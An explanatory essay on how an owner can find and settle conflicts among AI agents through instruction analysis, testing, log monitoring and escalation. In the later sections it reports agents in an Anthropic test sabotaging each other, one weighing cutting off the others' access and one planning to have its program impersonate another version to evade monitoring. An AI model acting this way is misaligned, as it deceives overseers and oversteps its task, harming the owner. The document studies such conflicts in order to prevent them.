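Finding some contradictions doesn't require a language model. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided the built-in instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into 56 blocks. One block told the agent to always use a to-do list tool, while others told it never to use that tool when saving or submitting code. Mason found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions like this one and many rules repeated in slightly different words. He judged that a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 by comparing the blocks' subjects and whether each block commands or forbids. But he had labelled the blocks by hand, so the result doesn't show how well a program would do with unlabelled text.

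Two rules can also conflict without sharing a word. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) describes a set of 12 rules for writing small programs. One rule required a function to keep the type of number it received, so that an input of 3.5 gave 29.75. Another required an error message for invalid input. With all 12 rules present, two models wrote programs that rejected 3.5 as invalid. When researchers showed the same models the rules and asked which ones conflicted with the number-type rule, neither named the error-message rule in five attempts. Running the program on 3.5 revealed the problem at once.

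The models did better on contradictions the researchers had deliberately written, though one found nine of 11 and the other only five. The failure on the number rule is a single case, so it doesn't establish a failure rate, but it suggests that an owner should run the agents as well as read their instructions.

All of these studies looked for contradictions inside one set of instructions. An owner could apply the same methods to several agents by combining their instructions into one document, but it is unknown whether the methods would be as accurate. Reading the instructions also can't establish how often separate agents will conflict. "Block late payers" and "keep regular customers able to order" conflict only when a regular customer pays late, which depends on the customers.

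### Testing agents together

An owner with many agents can't test every combination. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild* (Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues) gives the number of possible interactions among n features as 2ⁿ − n − 1, which counts every group of two or more. Five agents form 26 such groups, and 20 form 1,048,555. If testing pairs is enough, 20 agents need only 190 tests.

The best-known evidence that small combinations are enough comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), a study of failure reports for several kinds of software, including medical devices, a web browser and a NASA database. In the NASA system, a single condition caused about two thirds of the failures, and one or two conditions caused 93%. In the browser, one or two conditions caused 76%. No failure in the study needed more than six conditions.

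A condition in that study is something like an input value or a setting, so six conditions don't mean six agents. The loop between Collections and Sales occurs only when both agents are running, the customer is a regular and an invoice is late. A tester who ran the two agents together but used only new customers would miss it. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limited their conclusion to software whose behavior doesn't depend on complicated sequences of events, but an agent's behavior often does.

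The bigger difference is that an agent may act differently when nothing has changed. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated 512 of their test set-ups two or three times. Two runs of the same set-up matched on whether the agent used a particular skill 88.9% of the time. If two agents conflict in 10% of runs, a single test misses the conflict 90% of the time, and a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of catching it at least once (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). Testing all ten pairs of office agents this way would take 290 runs.

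Too few runs can also produce false alarms. In the experiment with the number rules, researchers removed one rule at a time to find out which was interfering with a second decision in the set. With three runs of each version, removing either of two rules seemed to solve the problem, but with nine runs, removing one of them solved it every time and removing the other solved it in only four runs.

A test can also miss conflicts if it checks only whether the agent completed its task. For each of 312 pairs of skills that do the same job, Yan and colleagues installed both skills in one programming agent. The agent completed the tasks about as often as before, but the share of runs in which it used the original skill fell by 19.9 percentage points. In one run, the agent saved changes to the project's history even though the original skill forbade this, and the task still counted as complete. A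 better test, like the one telephone engineers use for feature interactions, checks that everything each skill or agent achieves alone still holds when they run together.

A program can sometimes compare agents' work without running it. *The Specification Gap* (2026) tested a detector that looks for structural mismatches in code by different agents, such as one part that returns a list where another expects a dictionary. When the agents had very vague instructions, 96.7% of the detector's alarms were correct, but only 43.5% were correct when the instructions were complete. The detector also misses cases where two agents use different names for the same field, which was the problem with the invoice amounts in Muku's test.

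### Watching agents at work

Telephone researchers built feature managers that tried out the possible responses before anything reached the caller. An owner can rarely do this with AI agents, because running every agent several times is slow and expensive, and a manager can't take back an e-mail that has been sent. Looking for patterns in the log is more practical.

One pattern is two agents acting on the same event. If each log entry includes the message or alarm that prompted the action, a program can list every event with more than one response. Many of these responses will be harmless, as when a customer complaint leads to a hold on an invoice and a call from the manager. The program should flag them only when they also affect the same thing or when a customer would receive both.

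Repeated reversals are stronger evidence. A detector can record each value of a setting and raise an alarm when the setting returns to an old value for the second time, provided different agents made the changes. For files, it can compare hashes of the contents. This method would quickly catch the case of the blocked account, but not that of the three agents with different target languages, because each new version of their program differed at least slightly from the earlier ones. To catch that case, the detector would have to compare something simpler, such as the language the program was written in.

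Rejecting outdated changes doesn't solve this problem. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that refuses an agent's change to a file if someone else has edited the file since the agent last read it. The agent must reread the file before trying again. This stops agents from accidentally overwriting each other's changes, but Collections could read that the account is open and block it anyway.

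Telling agents about each other's changes can cause a loop. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8 and each agent corrects its own number whenever it hears about a change, x and y keep shrinking forever. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notices only from the higher rank to the lower. The first agent sets x to 4 and is finished. The second may already have set y to 4, but after the notice it changes y to 2 and is finished too. The result is the same as if the agents had taken turns.

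In a test on ten pairs of office and maintenance tasks chosen to interfere with each other, only 13% of runs without coordination ended correctly. With ranked notices, the share of correct runs was about five percentage points lower than when the agents took turns, but the agents finished 1.4 times as fast. In five of 100 runs, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

The method assumes that every agent can succeed regardless of which goes first. That was true of the repair and the trial copy, but not of Rust and Go. Notices prevent conflicts caused by outdated information, but not those caused by an owner's contradictory goals.

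### Measuring cancelled effort

Reversals are easy to see when a setting has two values. When agents push a quantity up and down by different amounts, an owner can calculate how much of their effort cancels out. The following measure is an illustration, not an established index. Give each action a plus or minus sign according to its direction, and let

cancelled effort = 1 − |sum of the signed actions| ÷ sum of their sizes.

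The cancelled effort is 0 if all the actions go the same way and 1 if they cancel completely. For the room with 3 kW of heating and 2 kW of cooling, it is 1 − |3 − 2| ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8, because four of the five kilowatts cancel, two of heating and two of cooling. By 16:00, the shop's agents had stopped ten servers 13 times and started ten servers 12 times. With stops counted as negative, the actions add up to −10 and their sizes add up to 250, so the cancelled effort is 1 − 10 ÷ 250 = 0.96.

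A high value doesn't prove anything is wrong. A machine that cools air to dry it and then reheats it could also score 0.8. A shop that buys 100 chairs and sells 100 chairs is working normally, but it scores 1 on its stock of chairs.

A low score can mislead too. If two agents each order enough paper for the whole office, their actions go the same way and the score is 0, although half the paper is unnecessary. The score also depends on the period measured, since five minutes would usually include either a stop or a start of the shop's servers, but not both. Many actions, including most changes to a document, have no natural plus or minus sign. The measure works best for comparing a quantity's score with its own past scores. For example, a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 after a new agent arrives is a good reason to look at the log.

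### Marks for owner and task

A detector can find conflicts between agents with one owner only if its data shows who owns each one. Stock exchanges solve this with identifiers on orders. An owner of AI agents could similarly label every account and logged action with the owner, the agent and the task. A program could then search for changes to the same file that have the same owner but different tasks.

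Two current standards help identify agents, but neither requires a mark for the particular task an agent is working on. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets an access token identify both the user and the program acting for the user. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, has agents publish a card with their name, provider and skills.

*MPAC* proposes a method closer to what an owner needs. Each agent must identify itself before sending anything else, and then declares its objective and what it will touch. A coordinator compares these declarations and reports conflicts, distinguishing agents that write to the same thing from agents with contradictory goals. The method depends on honest and complete declarations, so it has the same weakness as the filter.

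Marks would probably have helped Anthropic's three agents with different target languages. The agents had separate accounts on the shared machine, but an account name doesn't show whom an agent works for. When one agent considered cutting off the others' access, it called them u2 and u3 in its reasoning. If the machine had shown "same owner, task: move the program to Go", the agent would have had much less reason to suspect sabotage. In the accident with the math problems, marks might also have kept agents from blaming a safety filter when their programs stopped. But marks can't resolve the conflict when agents have contradictory goals, and nobody has tested whether agents would behave better with this information.

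The owner's system has to assign the marks, because agents may fake them. One of Anthropic's agents planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

### What should follow an alarm

If the office's log shows that the Collections and Sales agents have reversed each other's changes twice on the same account, the company can pause the agents, undo their changes, apply a rule about which agent goes first, or ask somebody to decide.

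A pause should cover only the shared variable, so that Collections can still deal with other customers. Lyu and colleagues tested a strict version, in which agents had to wait before accessing anything another agent was using. It prevented most errors but saved almost no time compared with having the agents take turns. Agents got stuck waiting for each other an average of 0.81 times per run, and the system then had to cancel one agent's work. In the office, a pause would only postpone the conflict, because the invoice would still be late when the agents resumed.

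A system can undo a change if it prepares for it. In *CoAgent*, every tool that changes something first saves what it needs to reverse the change, such as a copy of a database before deleting it. All 12 tools that could change the cluster had a working reversal. Payments and e-mails can't be reversed, so the system holds them back until every higher-ranked agent has finished. Few owners have a system like this. *Position* (2026) argues that multi-agent systems still lack versions, conflict detection and reversals that agents can use reliably.

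Stating which system takes precedence has the clearest test result. When Yan and colleagues' agent tried to open the rival skill first, a small program blocked it and told it to use the original one. The agent complied in 96% of 179 cases, and then did the things that only the original skill required about as often as in runs where it had opened that skill first. The timing helped, because in 97% of the runs in which the agent opened the rival skill first, it hadn't yet changed any files and so had nothing to undo. However, the test involved one agent choosing between two sets of instructions, and two agents with separate tasks may not comply as readily.

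A precedence rule is right only if the owner has decided which goal matters more. Otherwise, a rule that always favors Collections hides the fact that nobody has decided. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists deciding when a conflict needs outside judgment as an open research problem.

Agents can't be relied on to ask for that judgment. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), Lee, Kum and colleagues gave five small and medium-sized models two opposing roles, such as adviser to the buyer and adviser to the seller. The models identified the conflict in 72% of cases when asked directly, but mentioned it in only 22% of their answers to ordinary tasks. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), agents whose memory contradicted their instructions reported the contradiction in about one run in 20. Yan and colleagues' agents never asked the user to choose between two skills. Some of Anthropic's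 agents asked for a human, but usually after they had sabotaged each other.

The alarm system should therefore send the question itself, to someone with authority over both goals. In the office, that is the person to whom the heads of sales and collections both report. The message should include both agents' instructions, the recent changes to the account and what the conflict has cost so far.

The answer then has to reach both agents, or the same alarm will come back next month. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* suggests recording a decision as an example that a program can run. The manager might decide that a regular customer with a disputed invoice keeps an open account. The company would add this to both agents' instructions and create a matching test customer. After every change to either agent, it would check that the test customer's account was still open. In the small programming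 tasks, models followed such a record every time for the exact case it named. It worked no better than a written rule that clearly stated which cases it covered, but unlike a written rule, the company can run it to detect when an agent violates the decision.
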